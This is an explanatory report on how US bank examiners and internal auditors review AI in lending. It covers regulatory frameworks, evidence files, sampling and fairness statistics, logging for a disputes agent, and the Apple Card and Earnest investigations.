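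The OCC puts supplier risk under assurance rather than control, possibly because a bank using someone else's model also depends on that company for much of its evidence. If the supplier updates the language model in May, the bank's February test results are for a version it no longer uses. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when they rely on models that suppliers update continuously. A bank could test the model on a fixed set of 300 bank statements with known incomes, require the supplier to announce updates, and repeat the test after each one. The dated results would show an examiner which versions the bank had tested and whether an update had made anything worse.

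Banks may not know about all the AI they have bought. Cain points out that suppliers are adding AI to fraud monitoring, cybersecurity, productivity and customer service products, often with little visible change for the user. An inventory built from the bank's own development projects would leave out these features. An auditor could compare the inventory with the list of software contracts and ask each supplier what has changed since the last renewal. The Bank Service Company Act also lets federal regulators examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

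The last component covers internal audit and independent challenge. An examiner could first ask whether the audit plan includes the agent, since the bank may have drawn up the plan before the agent existed. The examiner could then ask for the working papers. If internal audit concluded that staff reviewed closures properly, the papers should show which closures the auditor tested, how the auditor chose them and what the reviewers had on their screens. An examiner can then repeat a few of the tests. Without that record, a report with a satisfactory rating gives the examiner little to rely on.

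Internal auditors can use the framework to plan their work, but it gives them weak criteria for findings. Its components describe what a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank that does none of it has not breached the framework. If a bank adopts its own rule, such as requiring a person to approve every closure, its auditors can report each exception as a breach of policy.

### What the framework means for banks

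The OCC describes its framework for reviewing banks' AI use as a resource for examiners. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI or how they manage its risks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may also use it at community banks, but should fit their work to the bank's size and complexity.

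Some banks may conclude that they can safely ignore the framework, and the OCC's other changes in 2026 support that conclusion. The August 2026 rule limits matters requiring attention (MRAs) to violations of law and imprudent practices that threaten material financial harm. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* notes that examiners must use objective facts and explain the basis for each MRA. The OCC has also published its internal MRA policy for the first time, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. A bank that receives an MRA for failing to follow one of the sixteen components could cite the policy, the rule and the framework's disclaimer.

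The other reading is that banks will treat the framework much like a requirement. In *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Schroeder (2026) reports for Reuters that such guidance is not legally binding but that banks typically comply with it closely. There is a precedent in the 2011 model risk guidance, which examiners treated much like law. Morrison Foerster's position is in between. It describes the framework as a view of what OCC examiners may consider.

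Both readings are partly right. The disclaimers and the August rule limit what the OCC can enforce, but not what an examiner can ask. A bank doesn't break a rule merely by being unable to say what its agent is allowed to do. It will probably get more questions, though, and the answers may reveal a violation, such as applicants not receiving a legally required notice. It makes sense for a bank to treat the sixteen components as a list of questions to prepare for, and to resist any suggestion that it must have them all in place.

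The limits on examiners may not last. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator argues that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

### The guide for state examiners

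Seven weeks before the OCC acted, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state regulators, released its AI Supervisory Framework. The framework is a resource for examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their examiners may use the guide's questions, document requests and risk tiers. The guide also covers generative AI, which federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

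The CSBS state guide and the OCC's framework are both optional tools for examiners, and both sort AI uses by risk. The OCC's framework consists mainly of considerations under each component and has no separate list of documents to request. Lenders can use the CSBS guide more directly because it lists the documents an examiner may want.

The guide also applies to more kinds of company. Many online lenders hold state licences and have no federal bank examiner. Some have no internal audit function either, so a state examiner may be the first independent person to ask for a model's records. The advocacy group Protect Borrowers says in its *Supervision Policy Blueprint* (2026) that states already have extensive powers to do this but have traditionally used them in limited ways. It describes supervision as essentially the ability to request and review a company's data without a subpoena.

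State examiners may also find it easier to issue a formal finding when a bank gives a weak answer. The August 2026 limits on MRAs apply to the OCC and the FDIC but not to state agencies, which act under their own laws. At a state-chartered bank that the FDIC also supervises, state and FDIC examiners could review the same untested chatbot, and only the state might be able to require the bank to fix it.

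Lenders can also use other published lists to prepare for state examiners. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's note on an industry framework of 230 control objectives, suggests that state regulators look to such guidance to understand emerging best practices. State insurance regulators piloted their own request form from January to September 2026, according to their national association, the NAIC (2026).

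### From the request letter to the findings

A bank usually learns what examiners want from a request letter, also called a scope letter or first-day letter. It lists the subject and period of the review, the start date, the documents the examiners want and the deadline for delivering them. No single legal deadline applies to every request. Large banks get requests throughout the year because OCC examiners work with them continuously.

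Suppose the OCC decides to review the invented lender's agent. On 1 March it sends a letter that covers the previous six months and asks for documents by 22 March. The first item could be an inventory of all AI models, agents and automated decision systems, with the owner, business purpose and risk tier of each. *Examiner First-Day-Letter Response Mapping*, an unofficial guide by a volunteer, judeper, on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives this example, which fits the inventory that Morrison Foerster describes in the OCC framework. The lender might also have to supply the agent's approval record, test results, supplier contract and internal audit reports.

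The bank needs one person to coordinate its answers to examiners. If the lending team reports 14 AI systems and the technology department reports 22, the examiners will want to know why. The bank should also record which version of each document it sent, because an agent that changed four times in six months may have four sets of test results.

After reading the documents, the examiners interview the people who wrote and use them. They might ask a loan officer to demonstrate a review using a closed application, and compare what they see with the written procedure. They may also choose their own sample, perhaps 40 closures from a complete list, because one chosen by the bank could leave out the difficult cases. The interviews and samples lead to further requests, which the bank often has only a few days to answer.

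If nobody recorded why the bank approved the agent, staff can write an explanation now, but they need to date it truthfully and say that they wrote it afterwards. Backdating it would be far more serious than the missing record, because corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

Examiners normally discuss their preliminary conclusions with managers so the bank can point out factual mistakes. They then send written findings, which may include matters requiring attention (MRAs) or less formal observations. The bank answers an MRA with a plan that names who will fix the problem and by when, and its internal auditors later confirm that the fix works. A bank that disagrees with a finding can appeal within the agency.

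### Who else can see the material

The public sees almost none of this because examination reports, MRAs and correspondence about them are confidential supervisory information. Under the OCC's rules, this information belongs to the agency even when the bank has a copy. The bank can share it with its directors and employees and, under certain conditions, with its outside lawyers, auditors and consultants. It can't publish an examination report or give one to a journalist or an investor without permission.

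If examiners find a fault in a supplier's model, the lender may need the OCC's permission before it shows the supplier the finding, which can complicate repairs. But the lender can usually describe the fault from its own test results without mentioning the examination.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a bank's copy of a document it prepared for its own business purposes does not become confidential supervisory information when examiners receive a copy, unless the document contains such information. A borrower who sues the bank might therefore obtain an internal audit report on the agent but not the examiners' opinion of that report. Federal courts recognise a qualified privilege for examiners' opinions and recommendations, which means that a judge can override it for good reason. The privilege does not protect purely factual material.

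To advise the bank on its legal risk, the lender's lawyers might commission a test of whether the agent closes more applications from one racial group than from another. Attorney–client privilege may keep the results from people who sue the bank. But a client who voluntarily shows privileged material to an outsider normally loses the privilege, and most federal appeals courts make no exception for material given to the government. Without a special rule, a bank would have a strong reason to keep the test from its examiners.

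In 2006, Congress provided that giving information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege towards others (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). It later added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A lender can therefore give the OCC a test of its AI system and still claim privilege when a refused applicant asks for the test in court.

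The protection has limits:

- The statute preserves an existing privilege and does not create one. If the lender runs the same test every month as routine compliance work, a court may decide that it was never privileged, even if a lawyer received a copy.
- It does not protect the bank from the agency that receives the material, so examiners can use the results in their findings.
- It covers only the listed authorities. A state attorney general who investigates a lender is generally not a bank supervisor, and a lender that volunteers the test there may lose its privilege.
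- A nonbank lender has to check which state agency is asking. The statute defines a state bank supervisor as the agency with primary authority over banks, and some states license other lenders through a different office.

The OCC has long held that its examiners can demand privileged material, which some banks' lawyers dispute. Either way, a bank should mark privileged documents before it sends them and keep a list of what it sent. It should also keep the lawyers' advice separate from ordinary test records. Otherwise the bank may be unable to show an outside auditor or a business partner any evidence of its testing without risking the privilege.

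## The evidence file for one credit model, worked through

A bank needs an evidence file for each important AI system so that it can answer examiners, auditors or a court. The file is an organised set of records showing how the bank approved, tested, changed and used the system, and how others audited it. Examiners' requests vary but cover much the same records, so a bank that keeps the file up to date does not have to assemble it in the few weeks after a request letter arrives. US rules do not prescribe one list of contents, but the financial industry and the US Treasury produced a detailed set of examples in February 2026.

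### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework on 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the framework adapts a general AI risk framework for finance. The general framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

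NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), divided into categories and subcategories. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by international financial regulators, describes the new framework as adding a fourth level, made up of control objectives, each with sample controls and "clear evidentiary expectations". According to *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that contributed to the work, there are 230 objectives: 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. A reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for every objective, or 920 examples of evidence in all.

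Under objective GV-1.1.1, the firm identifies the laws, regulations and contracts that apply to its AI and builds them into its policies and operations. Another objective, GV-1.1.3, covers procedures, including audits, for checking that AI systems comply with the law, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises it. To test GV-1.1.1, an auditor could pick a recent change in lending law and ask which procedure the bank changed as a result, who changed it and when.

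FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that a questionnaire sorts firms into four stages of AI adoption, with 21 objectives at the initial stage, 126 at the minimal, 193 at the evolving and all 230 at the embedded. A firm reads the descriptions from the most advanced stage downwards and stops at the first stage where any of six statements fits. The questionnaire therefore classifies the firm as a whole, not each AI system. KPMG's summary of the embedded stage includes AI that makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, so a small bank with one automated credit model could have as many objectives as a multinational.

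FTI Consulting also points out that a firm can't complete the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI, but building an inventory of AI is itself one of the objectives (GV-1.6). In practice, the bank has to make a rough inventory first and improve it later.

The framework is voluntary, and KPMG describes its examples as illustrative. An objective becomes a criterion for internal audit only when the bank adopts it. The framework's sources include SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US agencies replaced two months after the framework's release, and NIST's framework, which NIST is updating.

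The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to use the 230 objectives much as they use existing checklists for information security. They would ask where the bank has implemented a control, who owns it, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works. Federal and state examiners now have their own guides, so they may never work through the 230 objectives, but these questions suit those guides too. The firm advises that a system log is a stronger answer than a policy binder. Unlike a policy, which shows only what the bank intended, a log can show what happened to a particular applicant.

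### What the file contains

Suppose an invented bank uses a machine-learning model to approve or refuse credit card applications. It bought the model from a supplier and received 12,000 applications between July and September. In October its internal auditors ask for the evidence file:

| Item | What it proves | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The bank knows that it uses the model, who owns it and how risky it is | Whether the entry includes the cut-off that turns a score into a refusal |
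| Purpose and approval | Someone with authority approved a defined use on a known date | Whether staff now use the score for something else, such as setting credit limits |
| Data lineage | Where each input came from and which systems altered it on the way | Whether an input still means what it meant when developers built the model |
| Validation report | People who did not build the model tested it | Whether they tested the version now in use, and whether managers dealt with their objections |
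| Version history | Which version was running on any given day | Whether someone approved each change before its release |
| Decision logs | What the model received and produced for each applicant | Whether the log is complete and accurate |
| Overrides | When staff reversed the model's result, and their reasons | Whether the reversals favoured one group of applicants |
| Complaints | What applicants told the bank had gone wrong | Whether anyone traced similar complaints to a fault in the model |
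| Monitoring | How scores, approvals and defaults moved after launch | Whether anyone acted when a figure crossed its limit |
| Vendor contract | What the supplier must disclose and what the bank may inspect | Whether the bank has ever used those rights |

The records are most useful together. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes testing whether an organisation can quickly reconstruct one real outcome from checkable records. The organisation should be able to show what the system received and produced, who reviewed the result, what changed afterwards and which system was in use at the time.

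The auditor might choose a woman whom the bank refused credit on 3 September and give staff two hours to produce the records behind the decision. The decision log has her income, her estimated chance of default and the model version, 4.2. The version history gives 14 August as the release date of version 4.2. But the validation report dates from May and covers version 4.1, so staff need to find the record of the decision that the change was too small to need a new validation. An auditor who read each document separately could find them all satisfactory, and would see the gap only by following one applicant through all of them.

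Overrides can also change the gap in approval rates between racial groups. If loan officers reversed 200 refusals and 190 of those applicants were white, the bank's final decisions would be less even than the model's. An auditor who tested only the model's output would miss this.

Lineage records matter most when there is a problem with the data. Lowenstein Sandler warns that regulators may order a firm to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data. A bank that knows which data went into which version has a better chance of removing the affected records and training a replacement. The Cyber Risk Institute also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the components, dependencies and data sources behind each use. If the supplier announced a security flaw in a shared software library, the bank could use this list to check whether its card model contained that library.

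The Cyber Risk Institute argues that regulators should not expect firms to show exactly how a complex model reached a decision, because sometimes they can't. It favors relying mainly on testing, monitoring and documentation. This is reasonable for a system that sorts emails, but a US lender must still give a refused applicant specific reasons. The log for the card model therefore needs to include the main reasons for each refusal as well as the inputs and the score, and validators need to have tested whether the method that produces those reasons is accurate.

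### Completeness: 12,000 applications and 11,940 log entries

The auditor first checks whether the decision log is complete. The application system, which receives customers' forms, holds 12,000 records for the quarter. The decision log holds 11,940, which is 60 (0.5 per cent) fewer.

The auditor matches application numbers in both directions, looking for applications without a log entry and log entries without an application. Comparing totals would not be enough, because 100 missing entries and 40 duplicates would also leave a difference of 60. The auditor finds that 60 applications have no log entry, and finds no other discrepancies.

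Next the auditor looks at what the 60 applications with missing entries have in common. All of them arrived within 11 hours of the release of version 4.2 on 14 August. Random losses would be spread across all three months, so this pattern suggests that the release disrupted the logging. The application system shows that the bank approved 36 of these people and refused 24, but it does not have the model's inputs, score or reasons.

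The bank could run the 60 applications through version 4.2 again, but the new scores might differ from the originals because some inputs came from a credit bureau whose files on the applicants have changed since August. Staff can keep the new results if they label them as a reconstruction, but they can't present them as the missing log entries.

### Sampling: 59 records and one error

The auditor checks whether the log entries are accurate by comparing a random sample of decisions with the applicants' documents, the approved model version and the letters the bank sent. The auditor decides in advance what counts as an error, since it is tempting to excuse a mismatch after finding it.

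Suppose the auditor wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are wrong. If exactly 5 per cent were wrong, each record drawn at random would have a 0.95 chance of being right, and *n* records would all be right with a chance of 0.95^*n*. The auditor needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

Rounding up gives a sample of 59 records. If all 59 are right, the auditor can reject an error rate of 5 per cent or more at the chosen level of confidence. The number of applications hardly affects the sample size, so a bank with 1.2 million of them would also need 59 records.

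In this case, 58 records are right and one is wrong. The applicant's payslips support an income of $41,000, but the log has $14,000. One error in 59 is 1.7 per cent, which looks comfortably below the limit. But a sample with one error is also quite possible when the true rate is higher. To find the upper bound, the auditor looks for the error rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain no more than one error only 5 per cent of the time:

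(1 − *p*)^59 + 59*p*(1 − *p*)^58 = 0.05

The solution is about 7.8 per cent, so the auditor can't conclude that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are wrong.

An auditor who expects an occasional error can draw 93 records at the start, which allows for one error within the same limit. Drawing 34 more after finding one error in the first 59 gives less assurance, because the bank gets a second chance to pass. A log with 5 per cent of its records wrong would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time.

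The auditor also needs to find out how the error happened. If an employee swapped two digits, the error may be a one-off. If software that reads payslips swapped them, the same fault could affect hundreds of applicants, so the auditor should search all 12,000 applications for incomes that don't match the documents.

The matching test found all 60 missing log entries because it covered every application. A random sample of 59 applications would have had only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the 60, and a sample drawn from the log could not have included any, since those applications were not in it.

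### Fairness: a ratio of 0.81 and a z-score of 9.6

The auditor also tests fairness on all the applications, because 59 records would include only about ten Black applicants. US lenders generally may not ask card applicants their race, so the bank's analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are sometimes wrong, but the example treats them as correct and includes only white and Black applicants.

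The bank approved 6,200 of 10,000 white applicants (62 per cent) and 1,010 of 2,000 Black applicants (50.5 per cent). The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, which here is 0.505 / 0.62, or 0.81. The auditor takes the outcomes from the application system because the log is incomplete. If all the missing entries had been for refused Black applicants, the ratio calculated from the log alone would have been 0.84.

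A ratio of 0.81 is just above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 for judging employers' hiring tests. Many lenders use it too, but meeting it does not automatically protect them under lending law. If the bank had approved 19 fewer Black applicants, the ratio would have fallen below 0.80.

The ratio measures the size of the gap, but not whether chance could explain it. For that the auditor calculates a z-score, which is the gap divided by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if both groups had the same underlying approval rate. The bank approved 60.1 per cent of all applicants, so the calculation is:

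z = (0.62 − 0.505) / √(0.601 × 0.399 × (1/10,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.115 / 0.012 ≈ 9.6

Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and almost never produces a z-score of 9.6. The gap is therefore statistically significant, even though the ratio passes the four-fifths test.

The two measures can also disagree the other way round. Suppose a tiny lender approved 62 of 100 white applicants and 10 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio would again be 0.81, but the z-score would be only 1.0, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the card bank had instead approved 59 per cent of its Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.95 and the z-score 2.5, so the gap would have been small but still unlikely to be due to chance.

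Neither measure shows why the gap exists or whether it is lawful. The two groups may differ in income, debts or repayment history, so the auditor can ask the analysts to compare applicants who are similar in these respects. The auditor can then ask whether each factor predicts default well enough to justify its effect on the gap. The bank should also look for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that predict default as well but produce a smaller gap, as an outside monitor did at the online lender Upstart.

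The auditor's findings depend on the bank's policy. If the policy requires a review only when the ratio falls below 0.80, the bank has followed it. The auditor can still report that the policy ignores statistical significance and, in this quarter, left a large gap unreviewed. Another 230 Black applicants would have received a card if the bank had approved them at the same rate as white applicants. The audit committee can understand that figure more easily than a z-score.

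### Drift: a stability index of 0.03

A model can become less reliable because its applicants have changed. The population stability index compares the current spread of scores with an earlier one. The bank's validators divided past applicants into five equal bands by estimated risk of default, and the auditor counts how many of the new applicants fall into each. For each band, the auditor subtracts the earlier share from the current share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the earlier one:

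| Risk band | Earlier share | July to September | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Second | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| Highest risk | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |

The total is about 0.03. Under a common convention, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as little change, from 0.1 to 0.25 as worth investigating, and above 0.25 as a major shift. On this scale the card model's applicants have hardly changed, although more of them now fall into the riskier bands. The index does not show the direction of a shift, and would be the same if the order of the shares across the bands were reversed.

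A low index can also hide a serious fault. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants are self-employed and spread evenly across the five bands. If their incomes arrived as monthly figures, as with the invented loan model, the card model might put them all in the highest-risk band. That band would grow from 20 to 28 per cent and the other four would shrink to 18 per cent each, but the index would be only 0.035. The auditor should therefore calculate the index separately for groups such as self-employed people, and for individual inputs such as income.

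The index also does not measure whether the model still predicts well. To check that, the bank has to compare predictions with actual defaults, and most people who received a card in August have not yet had time to default. The index is useful as an early warning while the bank waits for those results.

The lending team probably calculates the index already. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from the body behind a widely used framework for internal controls, favours collecting information that serves both daily monitoring and audits. This avoids duplicate work and applies equally to a conventional model. But an auditor who relies on the team's dashboard will repeat any mistakes in it, so it makes sense to recalculate the index for at least one month from the original scores.

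### One finding in full

The missing log entries break a rule in the bank's own policy, so the auditor can write a formal finding:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Under the model policy, the bank must log the inputs, model version, score and main reasons for every card application before it sends a decision. |
| Condition | The log has no entry for 60 of the 12,000 applications from July to September (0.5 per cent). All 60 arrived within 11 hours of the release of version 4.2 on 14 August. The bank refused 24 of these applicants. |
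| Cause | The model continued to decide applications while the logging service was down. Nobody compares the log with the application system. |
| Effect | The bank cannot show how it reached the 60 decisions or check whether the 24 refusal letters gave the right reasons. The same failure could recur at any release and affect more people. |
| Action | Loan officers will reassess the 24 refusals. The technology team will change the software so that it holds an application when it cannot write to the log. The card team will compare the two systems every day. |
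| Owner | The head of card lending |
| Date | 15 December for the 24 refusals; 31 January for the software change and the daily comparison |

Whether the repair lasts depends on the cause the auditor records. If the auditor had written only that the logging service failed, managers could have restarted it and closed the finding. The auditor instead recorded that the model can make decisions without a log, which directs the repair at the design. Under IIA standards, auditors should work with managers to identify root causes where possible, since managers usually know the system better.

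The owner is the head of card lending because the card business owns the risk, even though the technology team will do some of the work.

### Ratings and working papers

The auditor rates each finding so that managers know what to fix first. A guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (2025) recommends well-defined criteria for judging significance. Under the standards, auditors consider how likely a problem is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. This auditor rates the missing entries as a medium finding, despite a failure rate of only 0.5 per cent, because the failure could recur at every release and affects the bank's ability to show that refusals were lawful.

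The auditor also needs to give the whole audit a conclusion, but should not average the ratings to reach it, because an average can hide one serious finding among nine trivial ones. In this case the auditor concludes that controls over the card model need improvement, since the log is incomplete, the accuracy test failed and the fairness policy does not address a large gap in approvals.

The working papers have to support that conclusion. The current IIA standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA's *New IPPF and global internal audit standards*. The standards require documentation that would let an informed and competent person repeat the work and reach the same results. Someone must also review the papers for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and the chief audit executive must approve them.

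For the completeness test, the papers would contain the two database queries, the date and time of each extract, the totals and the 60 application numbers. For the sample, they would contain the list of 59 records, what the auditor compared for each one, and the seed, or starting number, of the random number generator. A colleague who uses the same seed and list of applications should get the same 59 records, which helps show that the auditor didn't pick easy ones. The fairness papers need the method for estimating race and the exact version of the code, because a different method would assign some applicants to different groups.

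These papers contain incomes, addresses and estimates of race, so the bank needs to restrict who can open them. For most purposes, an application number is enough to identify an applicant.

### Retention, follow-up and the audit committee

The IIA standards leave the retention period to the law and the firm's own policy. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has to keep a consumer's application and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. But an applicant generally has five years to sue under the Act. If the bank deletes its logs after 25 months, it may comply with the retention rule but lack the evidence to defend a lawsuit filed in the fourth year, so it has good reason to keep the logs and old model versions longer. It also must not delete relevant records once it knows of an investigation or lawsuit.

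If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the bank needs a contractual right to copy them before the supplier's contract ends. FTI Consulting lists data lifecycle and retention (GV-1.1.6) among the framework's control objectives.

After the deadline, the auditor checks that managers have carried out the plan. In February, the auditor might ask staff to switch off the logging service in a test environment and submit ten applications. The repaired software should hold all ten. The auditor then examines several weeks of daily comparisons, covering at least one software release because the original failure occurred during a release.

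If managers miss the date, the auditor should obtain and record their explanation under the standards. If managers decide to leave a problem unresolved and the chief audit executive believes the risk exceeds what the bank has agreed to accept, the executive must raise it with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, with the board. The auditing guidelines of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, similarly call for board-level oversight so that the people who manage AI systems do not control the assessment. They also recommend an independent assessment at least once a year that covers outside suppliers' services.

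The audit committee needs the overall conclusion, the important findings with their owners and dates, and a list of overdue repairs, but not the 59 records. It should also learn what the auditor couldn't test. For example, if the supplier refused to show its training data, the committee should know that the audit's conclusion doesn't cover that data. The report should give both the ratio and the z-score for fairness, since directors who saw only a ratio of 0.81 and a four-fifths limit might think there was nothing to discuss.

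### An AI agent that handles card disputes

The card model is fairly easy to audit after the event. If the bank has kept version 4.2 and the inputs, the auditor can run the model again and should get the same score. Suppose the bank also uses an AI agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes in August that she did not make a $240 purchase. The agent reads her message, looks up the payment, asks the shop for proof of delivery and recommends refusing the claim. An employee approves the refusal.

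Running the agent again in November may produce a different answer, since language models vary and the supplier may have updated this one. The shop's records may also be different. The bank therefore has to record what happened at the time:

- **Prompts.** The customer's message, the bank's standing instructions and any documents that the agent read.
- **Outputs.** Everything the agent wrote, including drafts that it sent to staff and messages that it sent to the customer.
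- **Versions.** The language model and its settings, along with the versions of the instructions and connected tools.
- **Tool calls.** Each request that the agent made to another system, with the time and the data that came back.
- **Human approvals.** Who approved the refusal, when, and what was on the screen.

With these records, the auditor might discover that the shop's system returned proof of delivery for another customer's order, that the agent did not detect the different name, and that the employee approved the refusal four seconds after opening the file. The bank would then know to fix both the agent's check and the employee's review. Without a record of the tool calls, it would know only that the agent had recommended a refusal.

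Rerunning the agent can't replace these records. If the auditor gives the agent the original material 20 times and it recommends paying the customer seven times, the bank learns that the recommendation was unstable, but not why the agent recommended a refusal in August.

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a control from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, calls for logging agents' reasoning and decision factors as well as their actions. The reasoning can give an investigator useful leads, but it is weaker evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect what produced its answer. The payment system's own record of a tool call is more reliable because the agent did not write it.

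For the same reason, the bank should store the records where the agent can't alter them and check them against another system's records. If the payment system shows that the agent's account issued 1,500 refunds in a quarter and the agent's log contains 1,488, the auditor has 12 refunds to investigate. This is the same completeness test as for the card model, but it must cover every action, not only the final decision.

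Detailed logs are expensive to store and contain sensitive material, so a bank might keep full records for refunds and refusals but less for questions about opening hours. The bank may have less choice in the European Union, because the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, according to The Regulatory Review. US card rules also give the bank a reason to record exact times. The bank generally has to acknowledge a written billing dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. If the agent closes a dispute by mistake and nobody reopens it, the bank can miss that deadline without knowing.

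## Apple Card and Earnest: two state investigations of lending decisions

The outcomes of two state investigations depended largely on what the lender could prove about its past decisions. In 2019, customers accused Goldman Sachs of giving women worse terms than men on the Apple Card. The bank gave New York's financial regulator data on nearly 400,000 applicants and explained every decision that a complainant had questioned, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. In 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General, including that it had not tested its lending models for discriminatory effects and had given some applicants the wrong reasons for rejecting them. Earnest denied the allegations, which were never tested at trial.

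### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the app, while Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and set the credit limits. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

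Within days, the bank reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher limit. The quick reviews showed that the bank could reconsider a decision much faster than it had told customers, but the increases did not prove that the original limits were discriminatory.

Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status when it made credit decisions, and that a third party had reviewed those decisions for unintended bias, according to 9to5Mac's *Goldman Sachs offers to reevaluate Apple Card credit limits*. A lender can still discriminate without knowing applicants' gender, because other data can stand in for it. A spokesman for the New York regulator warned that an algorithm that discriminated against women "intentionally or not" would violate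 state law, according to BGR's *Goldman CEO Denies Apple Card Gender Bias* (2019).

### New York's analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants

The New York State Department of Financial Services looked for two legal categories of discrimination, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a characteristic such as sex in a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

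Investigators looked for disparate treatment by reading several thousand pages of records and written answers, interviewing witnesses and meeting both companies. They found no policy of lower limits for women and no sign that the bank judged women by different standards. The Department's statistical examiners looked for disparate impact by applying regression to the bank's records of New York applicants from the launch until the complaints, about 11 weeks. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. The examiners found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

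The result of such a test depends on which characteristics the analyst holds constant. Suppose a bank gives an average limit of $10,000 to applicants with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else. If 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have such a mortgage, men get $8,000 on average and women $6,000. A regression that holds mortgages constant would show no difference between the sexes. The bank would indeed be treating similar applicants alike, but the $2,000 gap would still exist, and someone would have to check whether having a mortgage predicts repayment well enough to justify it.

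The New York State Department of Financial Services found that, among the couples who complained about Apple Card, often only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The Department accepted these differences as lawful, but acknowledged that credit histories also reflect past discrimination and that its findings did not prove that access to credit was equal. It did not publish the variables in its regression, the size of any remaining gap or the method it used to identify applicants' sex. Readers therefore have to trust the Department's conclusion, although another examiner with the working papers could check it.

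The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. In every case, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments, and the decision appeared consistent with its policy. Such explanations can show that the bank followed its policy for each applicant, but testing whether the policy itself disadvantages women requires data on many applicants, which the regression used.

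The bank had also tested an unusual source of data, past purchases of Apple devices, on some applicants with little or no credit history. It used the data with their permission and offered limits of up to $2,500, but stopped when it concluded that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. A record of such a test is useful to an auditor because a lender that can't show that a variable predicts repayment will struggle to justify any disadvantage the variable causes.

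### Poor explanations and an unfinished disputes system

The Department criticized poor transparency and customer service. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit but, according to the Department, not when they approve a card with a low limit. The bank could explain these limits to a regulator but had not prepared its staff to explain them to customers. The Department blamed this partly on internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date.

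Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of how the bank sets credit terms. In June 2020 they also started a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying down card debt, to qualify for a card. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

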